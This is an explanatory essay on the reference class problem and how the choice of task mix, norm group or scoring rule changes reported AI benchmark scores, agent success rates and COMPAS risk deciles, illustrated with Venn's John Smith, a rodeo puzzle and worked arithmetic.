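# Reference class dependence in AI evaluations and explanations

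## What a reference class is and where one enters an AI measurement

A reference class is the set of cases to which someone assigns an individual case in order to give it a probability or a score. For example, an insurer might set a 50-year-old's premium using the death rate of all 50-year-olds in the country, or only of those who smoke, and the two groups would give different premiums. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the group the reference class problem, which dates from the nineteenth century. It matters for AI because most published numbers about AI systems, including scores on standard tests and rates of misbehavior, are averages over some set of cases. These numbers can change a lot when the set changes, even if the system stays the same.

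### John Smith's chances

The English logician John Venn illustrated the problem, in a book first published in 1866, with the question of whether a 50-year-old man named John Smith will live to 61. In Venn's example, eight out of ten men of 50 live that long, which suggests an 80% chance if we consider only Smith's age and sex. But Smith may also be English and have consumption (tuberculosis). Each attribute puts him in another class with its own survival rate, and he has indefinitely many attributes. Nothing about Smith determines which of these classes is the right one to use.

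The rates for one person's reference classes can differ widely. Venn made up figures for a man of 30 who lives in India and has cancer: 98 in 100 men of that age live another year, 90 in 100 residents of India do, and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. All three rates can be true at once. Venn thought the problem was minor when one class contains another, and he advised using the narrowest class with enough records. People have since proposed other rules. The problem is worse when the classes only overlap. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. These rates are compatible with nearly all consumptive Englishmen dying there and also with nearly all of them recovering. Only separate records for consumptive Englishmen would help one decide whether to go, and those records may not exist.

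Venn also noticed that such a rate depends on the mix of people in the class, and this condition carries over directly to AI. English visitors to Madeira include consumptives and healthy people, who may fare differently there, so a rate for English visitors holds only while the two groups keep travelling in the same proportions as in the records. Venn imagined an insurance office that could price a consumptive Englishman from either the English table or the consumptive table and come out right in the long run, until customers noticed that the consumptive table was cheaper. The consumptives would then all insure as consumptives, which would change the mix behind the English table and make its rate wrong even though nobody's health had changed.

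### One true probability, or many?

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as relative frequency, gave the standard statement of the reference class problem in 1949. To find the probability of a single future event, one must first put the event into a suitable reference class, but the event fits into many classes, and they give different probabilities.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises not only for people who think probabilities are frequencies but also, in some form, for the other main interpretations, including most of those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He also split it into two problems. The metaphysical problem is whether there is any such thing as *the* probability that Smith reaches 61, or only a probability relative to each way of classifying him. The epistemological problem is which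 of those relative probabilities should guide a person who has to form a belief or make a decision, such as an underwriter who has to charge a single premium.

Hájek addresses the metaphysical problem by treating conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as P(A and B) divided by P(B), which derives conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. Hájek instead starts with conditional probability as a function of two arguments, the second of which is the reference class. On this view, "the probability that Smith reaches 61" is incomplete, like "Smith is taller than". Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is a man of 50, and another given that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. The two do not conflict, and there is no further probability to find.

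This does not solve the epistemological problem. An underwriter with a complete list of conditional probabilities still has to choose which one to use, and nothing in the list determines that choice.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) replies to Hájek that fixing the reference class does not determine the probability, because two actuaries can agree to treat Smith as a consumptive Englishman of 50 and still use different mortality tables. That seems right. Höltgen also replies, more boldly, that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". On this account, predictions are useful when they are calibrated, meaning that over some set of cases they add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so users should choose a method they can expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about.

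Somebody still has to choose the sets of cases, but that choice is easier to defend. An underwriter can point to the policies the office sells, whereas nobody can defend a claim to have found Smith's true class.

### The three parts of a reported number

The number that someone reports about an AI system depends on the system, the scoring rule and a reference distribution. A reference distribution is a reference class with weights for how much each case counts. If s(x) is the system's average score on case x under the scoring rule, and w(x) is the weight on that case, with all the weights adding up to 1, then

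reported number = sum over all cases x of w(x) × s(x).

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, analyse AI agents this way. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Their smallest example has two tasks. The evaluator selects the first 75% of the time, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.2. The evaluator selects the second 25% of the time, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.8. The overall success probability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Swapping the two selection weights raises this to 0.65. The evaluator's selection weights and the agent's success probabilities can change independently.

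Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, find the same structure in benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. They order the questions by difficulty and write the score as the model's success rate at each level, averaged over the difficulties that the benchmark happens to contain. Counting every question equally therefore gives each level of difficulty a weight equal to its share of the questions. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined, the questions would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be spread evenly. They offer the even spread only as a default for when nobody knows which difficulties matter, so these figures are evidence of implicit weighting but do not prove the weights wrong.

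The other two parts of the scheme, the system and the scoring rule, also need care. The system is usually more than a model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) counts the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around the model), the stopping rule and the budget as parts of what an evaluator tests. The scoring rule can matter a great deal by itself, as in two examples where the mix of cases stays the same. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs with both expert and automatic labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranks first under those of an automatic judge built on GPT-4o-mini. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, scores rise by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points when a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, rather than if a single attempt does.

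The reference distribution enters different kinds of measurement at different points:

- A risk score about a person depends on a norm group, the sample of people against which an assessor converts the raw score to a rank or a rate.
- An attribution, a number for how much an input feature contributed to a model's output, depends in methods such as Shapley values on background data, the cases whose values stand in for features that the method treats as absent.
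- A benchmark score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains and in what proportions.
- A claim that a system performs at "human level" depends on which people took the test.
- A rate of bad behaviour, such as one deceptive answer in a thousand, depends on the prompts that the testers sent, which may look little like the prompts that users send.

### Model A

An invented case keeps the arithmetic simple. Model A solves 90% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. On a test with 80% short tasks and 20% long ones it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76%. On a test with the proportions reversed it scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34%. The model is the same in both tests, and so is the scoring rule. In general the score is 20 plus 70 times the share of short tasks, so an evaluator with a free hand over the mix could report anything from 20% to 90%. (Whether model A beats some model B can depend on the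 mix too.)

This dependence is different from sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of tasks, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the 80/20 mix and gives the model one attempt at each. The standard error is about 4.3 points, so the result will usually be between 68% and 84%. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, and the result will almost always be within a point or so of 76%. Adding tasks will not bring the result closer to 34%, which is the score for a different mix. The confidence interval that evaluators report with a score normally accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of mix.

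Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the uncertainty makes this exact. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ N) ÷ M.

If every short task has a 90% chance of success and every long one a 20% chance, the variance between tasks on the 80/20 mix is 0.0784 and the average variance within a task is 0.104. Repeating attempts on the same 100 tasks can therefore reduce the standard error from 4.3 points to 2.8 at best. Drawing more tasks shrinks both terms in the standard error formula, but the formula does not include the 42-point gap between the two mixes. Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and extra tasks from the same mix cannot correct it either.

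A company can work out the score for its own mix of tasks if the evaluator publishes the 90% and the 20% separately and the company knows from its logs what proportion of its tasks are long. Huang uses this method, called direct standardization, which multiplies the success rate in each group of tasks by that group's weight in the population of interest and adds the results. It works only for groups that the evaluator tested. If the company also has projects that take a week, and the test had none, reweighting the 90% and the 20% can't give the company's score. Someone who knows only the overall 76% can't reweight at all, because a success rate of 76% on both kinds of task would produce the same figure.

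A change in the system's behaviour can produce the same change in score as a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose the score rises from 76% to 80% after an update. The new version may solve 40% of long tasks where the old one solved 20%, or the model may perform exactly as before on a new test with about 86% short tasks. Only the separate success rates for short and long tasks distinguish the two cases. The same confusion can arise after release. If users learn that model A is bad at long tasks and stop giving it any, its success rate in use rises even though the model hasn't improved. Venn's insurance tables went wrong for the same reason.

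This assumes that the model's chance of success on a task does not depend on the tasks around it. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next might do better on long tasks after a run of short ones. Changing the mix of tasks would then change the agent's behaviour too, and the 90% and 20% success rates would no longer be constant.

### Estimand and target population

So 76% and 34% are both correct, and the mistakes are in the claims that people attach to them. Such a claim should specify what statisticians call an estimand, the exact quantity that an analyst wants to estimate. The estimand includes a target population, which is the set of cases about which the claim is supposed to hold. Lundberg and colleagues argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that every quantitative study should be able to state its estimand in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model.

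"The share of the tasks submitted by this company's customers in October that model A would complete at the first attempt, according to each task's own tests" is a well-defined quantity. "How good model A is" is too vague to be one, because it doesn't specify which tasks count or what success means. If 80% of the October tasks were long, the right figure is 34%, and 76% is wrong however precisely it was measured. The reference distribution is the mix of tasks used to compute a number, and the target population is the set of tasks that the claim covers. The number can mislead readers when the two differ and nobody mentions it.

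*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator might compute the same percentage for both from one set of answers, but generalized accuracy has a different uncertainty because the questions are only a sample of that population. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, the uncertainty intervals on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

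The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty in most of the claims people want to make, but using it assumes that the benchmark's questions are a fair sample of the "similar" ones. An evaluator who doesn't say in what respect the questions are similar has the same problem as the underwriter deciding which men are "like" John Smith.

Stating the estimand answers Hájek's epistemological question for one purpose at a time. A buyer whose work is mostly long tasks should use the 34%, a buyer with mostly short tasks should use the 76%, and these choices don't conflict. The choice is harder for a developer about to release a model, who has no usage logs yet. The developer has to forecast the target population, and there may be good arguments for either mix until people start using the model.

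## Rules for choosing a reference class

Knowing what a number is for narrows the choice of reference class, but several candidates often remain. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have proposed rules for choosing among them. No rule works in every case, but seeing how they fail helps readers decide what to ask about a published number.

A legal puzzle published by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977 is a good test of rules for choosing a reference class. Most of the people at a rodeo got in without paying. Nobody issued tickets, so a court has only statistics to help it decide whether a particular attendee paid. In Bolinger's version, from *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, the statistics conflict. Alfred is the only attendee who is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Of all the attendees, 99% did not pay, compared with 10% of the former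 scouts and 33% of the Canadians. So the probability that Alfred didn't pay is 0.99, 0.10 or 0.33, depending on the class.

Some of the rules need counts as well as rates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attendees paid. Nine of the ten former scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. This rules out the attendees as a whole, since the former scouts and the Canadians are both narrower classes. The narrowest class is the Canadian former scouts, but Alfred is its only member, and whether he paid is the question. That leaves 0.10 and 0.33, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

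Hájek objected to the rule because classes that merely overlap can't be ranked by narrowness and because "reliable" is vague. Alfred's case illustrates both problems.

Ranking the classes by size would make Alfred's number depend on how many Canadians turned up, which seems a poor reason to change one's mind about him. There are three Canadians and ten former scouts, so the Canadians are the smaller class and Alfred gets 0.33. If eight more Canadians had turned up, the former scouts would be the smaller class and he would get 0.10. Reichenbach accepted that his rule gives no answer when classes overlap like this. Thorn recounts in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to collect more data on people who belong to both classes, but at this rodeo there is nobody else to collect data on.

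Statistics can make "reliable" less vague. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, points out that the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so we can calculate how uncertain the average for a small class is. If the three Canadians are a sample of Canadians who go to rodeos, then one non-payer in three is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 79%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. For one former scout in ten, the range is about 2% to 40%. If we care only about the three Canadians who were there, one in three is exact. Someone still has to decide how wide a range is too wide for a given use.

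A worse problem arises even with plenty of data. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Eric, a patient with jaundice, when 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. Eric also belongs to a narrower class, which contains all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric. The hepatitis rate in that class is close to zero, and the statistics for it are excellent. We can build similar classes for Alfred. "Everyone who paid, plus Alfred" has a non-payment rate of at most 9%, while "everyone who didn't pay, plus Alfred" has a rate of at least 99.9%. Both are narrower than the class of attendees.

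Some classes clearly should not count. Two later philosophers, Henry Kyburg and John Pollock, proposed restrictions that exclude classes defined with an "or", such as "paid, or is Alfred". Bacchus and colleagues reply that this throws away good information too. In their example, someone knows that Tay-Sachs disease affects 2% of babies in two populations taken together, Jews of eastern European descent and French-Canadians from a certain area. The only rate this person has is for an "or" class.

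### Letting the more specific class win

Kyburg, who worked on the problem from 1961, turned Reichenbach's advice into a formal procedure. The procedure in *Objective Probability* (Kyburg, 2013) starts with a table of every class we know the individual belongs to and the rate in each. When two classes have different rates, we delete the larger class if it contains the other, and delete both if neither contains the other. Any remaining classes have the same rate, which is the probability.

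For Alfred, the row for former scouts eliminates the row for attendees, and then the rows for former scouts and Canadians eliminate each other. No rows remain, so the probability that Alfred failed to pay is undefined. If nobody had looked up the rate for Canadians, the probability would have been 0.10.

Kyburg's remedy was to express rates as intervals. A class we know nothing about gets the interval from 0 to 1, and two classes conflict only if neither interval lies inside the other. Every class has an interval, so there is always an answer. For Alfred, the remaining class is Canadian former scouts, and the answer is the interval from 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

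Bacchus and colleagues give a medical example that makes this look even worse. Fred has high cholesterol, and 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, so on Kyburg's rules his probability of heart disease is 0.15. Then we learn that Fred is also a heavy smoker and that 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. Because we know nothing about people who are both, his probability becomes "between 0 and 1", which gives us no guidance even though both rates are fairly low.

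Intervals do help when the more specific class has poor data. In another example from Bacchus and colleagues, we want to know whether a magpie called Tweety chirps. Between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but we know only that at most 99% of magpies do. Always preferring the more specific class would give the useless range of 0% to 99%. Kyburg's strength rule gives 70% to 80% instead, because the range for birds is more precise and lies within the range for magpies.

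However, this means a small change in an estimate can change the answer abruptly. If the upper limit for magpies were 0.8, the interval for birds would still lie inside the one for magpies, and Tweety's probability would be 0.7 to 0.8. If the limit were 0.79, the two intervals would conflict, the narrower class would win, and Tweety's probability would be 0 to 0.79. A change of 0.01 in a vague estimate shouldn't matter that much. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* also argues that a later version of the approach, by Kyburg and Choh Man Teng, gives unreasonable probabilities when narrowness and precision favor different classes.

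The procedure may also be impractical with a realistic amount of knowledge. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) describes a first attempt to program it. The running example is whether the New York Mets will win their next baseball game, given that they are playing at home, that Dwight Gooden is pitching and that Keith Hernandez is batting. Most of the computing goes into finding every class the game belongs to and then proving which classes contain which others. Loui reduced the computation by restricting how the program could describe classes, but little of it can be done in advance because any fact stored in the system might turn out to matter. Loui judged the method promising for tasks like diagnosis, where avoiding errors is more important than speed.

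### Classes that no further division changes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed instead using the broadest homogeneous class that contains the individual. A class is homogeneous for a given outcome if no relevant way of dividing it changes the probability of that outcome. Broader classes have more data, and homogeneity is supposed to ensure that the extra members don't distort the estimate.

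The rule is good at exposing bad classes. The crowd at the rodeo is not homogeneous, because separating out the former scouts takes the rate from 99% to 10%. Bolinger discusses a real incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner when a woman handed him a coat check ticket and ordered him to fetch her coat. The other Black men in the club were all attendants, so most members of the class she used were staff. But the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin wore a suit, so dividing the class by clothing would have changed the answer completely.

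It is much harder to show that a class *is* homogeneous. Someone would have to check every possible division, including divisions by facts that nobody recorded. And if we may divide a class in any way we like, we can divide the former scouts into those who paid and those who didn't. Then no class is homogeneous unless its rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Salmon needed a restriction on the allowable divisions, just as Reichenbach needed one on the allowable classes. (Multicalibration, a computable relative of homogeneity, avoids the difficulty by fixing in advance the collection of groups to check.)

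Small reference classes can also mislead. Suppose five of the ten former scouts are wearing blue shirts. Only one of the ten didn't pay, so the non-payment rate is 20% in one half and 0% in the other, as it would be for any division into two fives. We need some way to tell a real difference from an accidental one, a problem statisticians have long worked on.

### Choosing a class the way statisticians choose a model

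In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) argues that choosing a reference class and choosing a statistical model are the same problem. A class that is too broad ignores information about the individual, just as a model with too few parameters misses real patterns. A class that is too narrow treats coincidences as informative, just as a model with too many parameters fits noise and predicts new cases badly. Cheng proposes that courts compare classes using the formulas statisticians use to score models on fit, with a penalty for complexity.

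Cheng, a law professor, uses the example of a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill. To win her case, the woman tries to show that the spill doubled her risk, so she wants her risk without the spill to look small. Her lawyers will compare her with women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant's lawyers will point out that she smokes. A jury would reject a class like "women who own blue handbags, like sushi, and drive a red sedan", but no competent lawyer would propose one. Both sides will offer plausible classes, so the jury's intuition won't help much.

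One common formula is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed data under the model. A lower AIC is better. Here are the AICs for three ways of classifying the crowd, using the counts above.

| Classification | Rates fitted | AIC | Alfred's probability of not having paid |
|---|---|---|---|
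| One rate for everyone | 1 | 114.0 | 0.99 |
| Canadians and everyone else | 2 | 101.0 | 0.33 |
| Former scouts and everyone else | 2 | 26.3 | 0.10 |

The scout classification wins easily, so this method gives an answer where Reichenbach's and Kyburg's did not. That answer seems right if the court has to choose between a plaintiff who proposes the whole crowd and a defendant who proposes the former scouts. Cheng claims only that the method can pick the better of the two sides' proposals, which is all a court has to do. Nobody knows how to find the best possible class.

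I don't think the score settles whether 0.10 is better than 0.33 for Alfred, though.

The scout classification wins because it describes the crowd better, accounting for nine of the ten people who paid. Neither classification provides evidence about how being Canadian and being a former scout combine.

*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* raises a further objection, that criteria like the AIC can't correct for overfitting when people design a model after looking at the data, or when they consider too many models without a positive reason for each. Lawyers do both when they propose reference classes. For example, a lawyer could find out where the ten payers had sat and propose "people in these ten seats" as a class. That classification would get an AIC of 4, the best possible score with two rates, but it would be worthless for predicting who pays at the next rodeo.

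Franklin, a mathematician replying to Cheng, adds that the AIC is only one respectable option. Another is to smooth the data by averaging over nearby cases, choosing the amount of smoothing by testing how well the result predicts cases left out of the calculation. Franklin prefers a simpler approach, which is to find the features that correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. This improves on Reichenbach's rule because it doesn't narrow a class by irrelevant features such as shirt colour. But for Alfred it again selects the class of Canadian former scouts. Franklin borrows a similar case from S. F. Barker's 1957 book *Induction and Hypothesis*, in which Jones is a Texan philosopher, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem "unsolved" and suggests that the parties may have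 to argue about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth.

So choosing a class still takes some judgment. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo concluded from this that mathematical models of evidence had achieved little. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) argues in reply that a witness can choose a class by judgment and a court can still use formal analysis to evaluate the inference. That seems the better view, because a calculation from a debatable class is still useful if everyone can see which class was used.

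### Causes and purposes

Knowledge of causes can help in choosing a reference class. In a drug case that Franklin discusses, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler, had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, but nobody thought toll collectors were the right comparison, because there was no reason to think the job affected how much heroin he carried.

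Causal knowledge could help with Alfred too. Suppose the former scouts paid because they came as a group and the organiser bought everyone's admission. If Alfred came with the group, 0.10 looks right. If he came alone, his years in the scouts are probably weak evidence of whether he paid, so the rate for former scouts shouldn't count for much.

This works less well when both features matter. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. We may know the effect of each drug on its own, but together their effects might add up or cancel out, or the combination might do harm. Devanesan argues that without some evidence about the interaction, no probability would be rational to adopt. He was answering a proposal that doctors should treat an individual patient's risk as a degree of belief, which doesn't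 help because the doctor still has to decide which statistics the belief should follow.

The purpose of a question can sometimes determine the reference class without any causal knowledge. If the rodeo's owner wants to know how much money the gatecrashers cost, the right class is the whole crowd, and the answer is 990 unpaid admissions, regardless of Alfred's scouting history. If the owner is deciding whether to send inspectors to check the former scouts, the right figure is the 10% for that group. But if the owner is deciding whether to fine Alfred, the purpose doesn't resolve the conflict between the two classes, because Alfred belongs to both.

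Even so, the conflict may not matter to the decision. A civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely than not. Both 0.10 and 0.33 are below one half, so the court shouldn't fine Alfred on either figure, and only the 0.99 would support a fine.

Passing that threshold might not be enough. In Bolinger's simpler version of the case, 500 people attend and only 25 pay, so any given attendee is 95% likely to be a gatecrasher. It still seems wrong to fine someone on that basis. Bolinger argues that treating a claim as settled requires evidence good enough to ignore the chance of error, given the consequences of a mistake, and a mistake here would wrong someone who paid. This is a plausible account of how good the evidence has to be, but it doesn't settle which class a court should use when different classes give different probabilities.

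### Giving an interval, or combining the rates

When no rule picks a single class, an honest response might be to report a range. For Alfred, the range from 0.10 to 0.33 shows how far the two classes disagree, but the answer could lie outside it. As Thorn notes, the rates in two overlapping classes place no constraint on the rate among people who belong to both, unless one of the rates is 0 or 1. For example, all Canadian former scouts could sneak into rodeos. The rates guarantee only Kyburg's range, from 0 to 1.

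Bacchus and colleagues think that giving up like this defeats the purpose, since people still have to act when the evidence conflicts. They would combine the rates. Loui and Thorn both give a formula for doing so. If the rates in the two classes are x and y, the combined probability is

xy ÷ (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)).

The idea is to build a new class by pairing each former scout with each Canadian and keeping only the pairs in which both people paid or neither did. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 18 pairs of payers. One scout and one Canadian didn't pay, which makes one pair of non-payers. So the non-payment rate is 1 in 19, or about 0.05. Alfred paired with himself belongs to this class, and Thorn argues that the class is more specific than either of the original two, so its rate should take priority.

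The formula has some attractive properties. If 60% of the people on one side of a building own cars and 40% of the people on its third floor do, the formula gives a 50% chance that someone who lives on that side of the third floor owns one. Two rates above one half produce an estimate higher than either, and two rates below one half produce an estimate lower than either, which is why Alfred's 0.05 is lower than both 0.10 and 0.33. This makes sense if the two facts are separate pieces of evidence, but if the Canadians paid for the same reason as the scouts, the formula counts that reason twice.

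The formula also leaves out the 99% rate in the crowd. Suppose we start from that rate and assume that scouting and nationality are independent among both payers and non-payers. Learning that Alfred is a former scout divides the odds that he didn't pay by 891, and learning that he is Canadian divides them by 198. The resulting odds are about 0.0006, roughly a hundredth of the formula's answer. Both calculations assume a kind of independence, and nobody has data on Canadian former scouts to check either one.

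We can deduce from the counts that Alfred paid. Nine former scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so someone who paid must be in both groups, and Alfred is the only person who is. None of the rules for choosing a single best class lead to this conclusion, because each uses one rate and discards the rest. Bacchus and colleagues make this complaint about reference classes in general. They instead consider all the possible worlds that fit what we know, treat them as equally likely, and calculate the share in which the claim is true. The deduction about Alfred depends on the exact numbers. If 20 of 2,000 attendees had paid, with the same former scouts and Canadians, all three rates would be the same and Alfred might or might not have paid.

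### Probabilities as predictions of a model

Höltgen, who holds that the reference class problem is not a real one, would say that the search for Alfred's probability is misguided. On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which includes a choice of which facts to consider and a way of turning them into a number. Alfred has no probability apart from such methods, so the three figures do not contradict each other.

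Calibration on the cases one cares about is what matters, and Höltgen explains why with the example of an umbrella. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit, and being caught without one in the rain is a loss of 3. Carrying the umbrella is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above that threshold and on the days below it, the total loss over all the days will be exactly what the forecasts implied. This holds even if there is no such thing as a true chance of rain on a given day.

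In the crowd of 2,000, one method gives everyone a 0.99 probability of not having paid. A second gives former scouts 0.10 and everyone else about 0.994. A third gives Canadians 0.33 and everyone else about 0.991. Each method correctly predicts 1,980 non-payers in total, so all three are calibrated on the crowd. An owner who wants to estimate lost revenue can use any of them.

Suppose a steward has to decide whom to question, and the errors are weighted as in the umbrella example, with 1 for questioning someone who paid and 3 for missing someone who didn't. The steward should question anyone whose probability of not having paid is above 25%. That means leaving Alfred alone under the second method and questioning him under the third. Calibration on the whole crowd can't settle which method to use. Calibration on the former scouts favours the second, and calibration on the Canadians favours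 the third. The steward therefore has to decide which group matters, which is the original choice of reference class in a different form.

Höltgen recognises that calibration is a property of many predictions, and that we can't assume it will hold for a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. A good track record still gives some reason to trust a single prediction. For example, if a method is off by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 would show an average error below 0.05. But this helps only if the new case resembles a draw from the same population, and deciding whether it does requires a judgment about reference classes.

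Höltgen's argument addresses the worry about true probabilities and gives users a good test for any method they apply many times. Users still have to choose a reference class in practice. The argument makes that choice easier for the owner, who cares about the whole crowd, but is little help to a court that will judge Alfred once.

### Three questions for an AI measurement

People use most AI measurements to make many decisions, so choosing a reference class for them is more like the owner's problem than the court's. The rules suggest three questions to ask about any such measurement.

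The first rule is that the class should fit the decision. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to summarise discharge letters, and the developer reports that 88% of the system's summaries are accurate. If the developer tested the system on news articles, the hospital needs a reason to think that discharge letters are similar to news articles in the ways that affect accuracy.

The second consideration is whether the class contains enough data. The hospital might find that the test included three discharge letters and that the system summarised one of them correctly. Discharge letters are the right class, but one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 79%. The hospital would do better to test the system on a few hundred of its own letters than to rely on either figure.

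The third is whether a further division changes the answer. Suppose the hospital runs that test and also gets 88%, with 95% accuracy on short letters and 60% on long ones, which make up a fifth of the total. If the hospital accepts any system above 80%, this one passes overall, but the division shows that it shouldn't be used on long letters. The hospital could divide the letters further by ward, author or language, but each division leaves fewer letters in each group, so at some point the differences will be mostly noise. It can sensibly stop when no further division that the data can support would change what it does.

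The hospital should also choose its groups before it sees the results, or check them on new letters. With enough ways to divide the letters, someone could find a group on which the system looks excellent, just as the lawyer could find ten seats full of people who had paid.

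## Norm groups in risk scores about people

Courts, prisons and probation services use risk scores to judge how likely someone is to reoffend. An assessor answers a fixed list of questions about the person, and a formula turns the answers into a raw score. The raw score means little by itself, so the assessor compares it with the results of a norm group, people who have already had the same assessment. This gives a rank ("higher than 70% of the group") or a rate ("10% of people with this score reoffended within five years"). The same raw score can give a different rank or rate if the assessor uses a different norm group.

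Ranks take much less work to produce than rates. A rank requires only the norm group's raw scores, but to get a rate, someone has to follow the group for years and count who reoffends.

### COMPAS deciles

COMPAS, first developed by the company Northpointe in 1998, is software that US criminal justice agencies use to assess defendants and prisoners. Its scale for general reoffending combines 25 items into a raw score, which ran from −2.84 to 1.87 in Northpointe's norm data. The software converts the raw score to a decile from 1 to 10. According to the company's manual, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe set the cut-offs by sorting the norm group's raw scores from lowest to highest and dividing them into ten equal groups. On the main risk scales, deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

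A decile of 8 means that about 70% of the norm group had lower raw scores and about 20% had higher ones, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe warns in the manual that deciles have only this relative meaning. If the norm group consists of highly violent people, someone with a low decile for violence may still be dangerous.

The manual lists eight norm groups. Each sex has one for prison and parole, one for jail, one for probation and a default composite of all three. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), each agency chooses its norm group with the company's guidance and can also move the cut-offs between risk levels. For example, a rural community might treat a violence decile of 7 as high, while a city might keep the threshold at 8 or raise it to 9.

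The choice of norm group could change a person's risk level. Under Northpointe's cut-offs for the composite group, a raw score of −0.05 on the general reoffending scale falls between −0.20 and 0.00, which is decile 6, or medium risk. Suppose that raw scores run 0.4 higher in a prison norm group than in the composite, and 0.4 lower in a probation group. (These shifts are invented, and each is about half a standard deviation.) The same person would be in decile 4 (low risk) compared with the prison group, and in decile 8 (high risk) compared with the probation group.

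Ranks can also exaggerate small differences when many people in the norm group have the same score. On the scale for current violence, about 70% of the composite group have the lowest possible score, 8, and Northpointe puts all of them in decile 1. The next score, 9, is in decile 8, so one raw point moves a person from low to high. The same point would make less difference in a more violent norm group, because fewer people would be tied at the lowest score.

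### Wisconsin's prisoners and probationers

Wisconsin's corrections department used the composite group for both prisoners and people it supervised in the community. A draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, compares 3,546 prison assessments and 17,593 community assessments from 2012 and 2013 with that group. On every scale, the community scores were lower than the composite group's and the prison scores were higher. The draft gives the direction of these differences but not their size. It attributes them to the composite group's mix of people in prison, in jail, on parole and on probation, since a population of only one kind will usually differ from the mix.

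If Wisconsin's prisoners are more likely to reoffend than its probationers, their higher deciles under the composite norm group are useful information. A prison-only group would remove that information by putting about a tenth of prisoners in each decile. A prison manager with treatment places for one prisoner in ten might prefer the prison-only group, because the manager only has to rank prisoners against each other. An official dividing a budget between prisons and probation needs a group that includes both prisoners and probationers.

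The composite norm group may have the right mix of correctional categories even if the people within each category are unrepresentative. Northpointe chose the group's proportions to match the national correctional population, with 52.6% of the 7,381 assessments from probation agencies, 33.8% from prisons and parole agencies, and 13.6% from jails. But New York supplied only probationers, Georgia only prisoners, and Michigan and Ohio only people in jail. Anyone who compares the probation and prison norm groups is therefore also comparing New York with Georgia and other states.

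The draft recommended a Wisconsin norm group, and the department adopted one for new adult assessments on 25 January 2016. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (Wisconsin Department of Corrections, 2016) announced the change. The group for the standard assessment contained 76,776 cases, which were more recent than those in the composite and about ten times as numerous. The department expected only slight shifts in people's risk levels and did not rescore earlier assessments. Two people with identical answers could therefore get different deciles if one was assessed before the change and the other after it.

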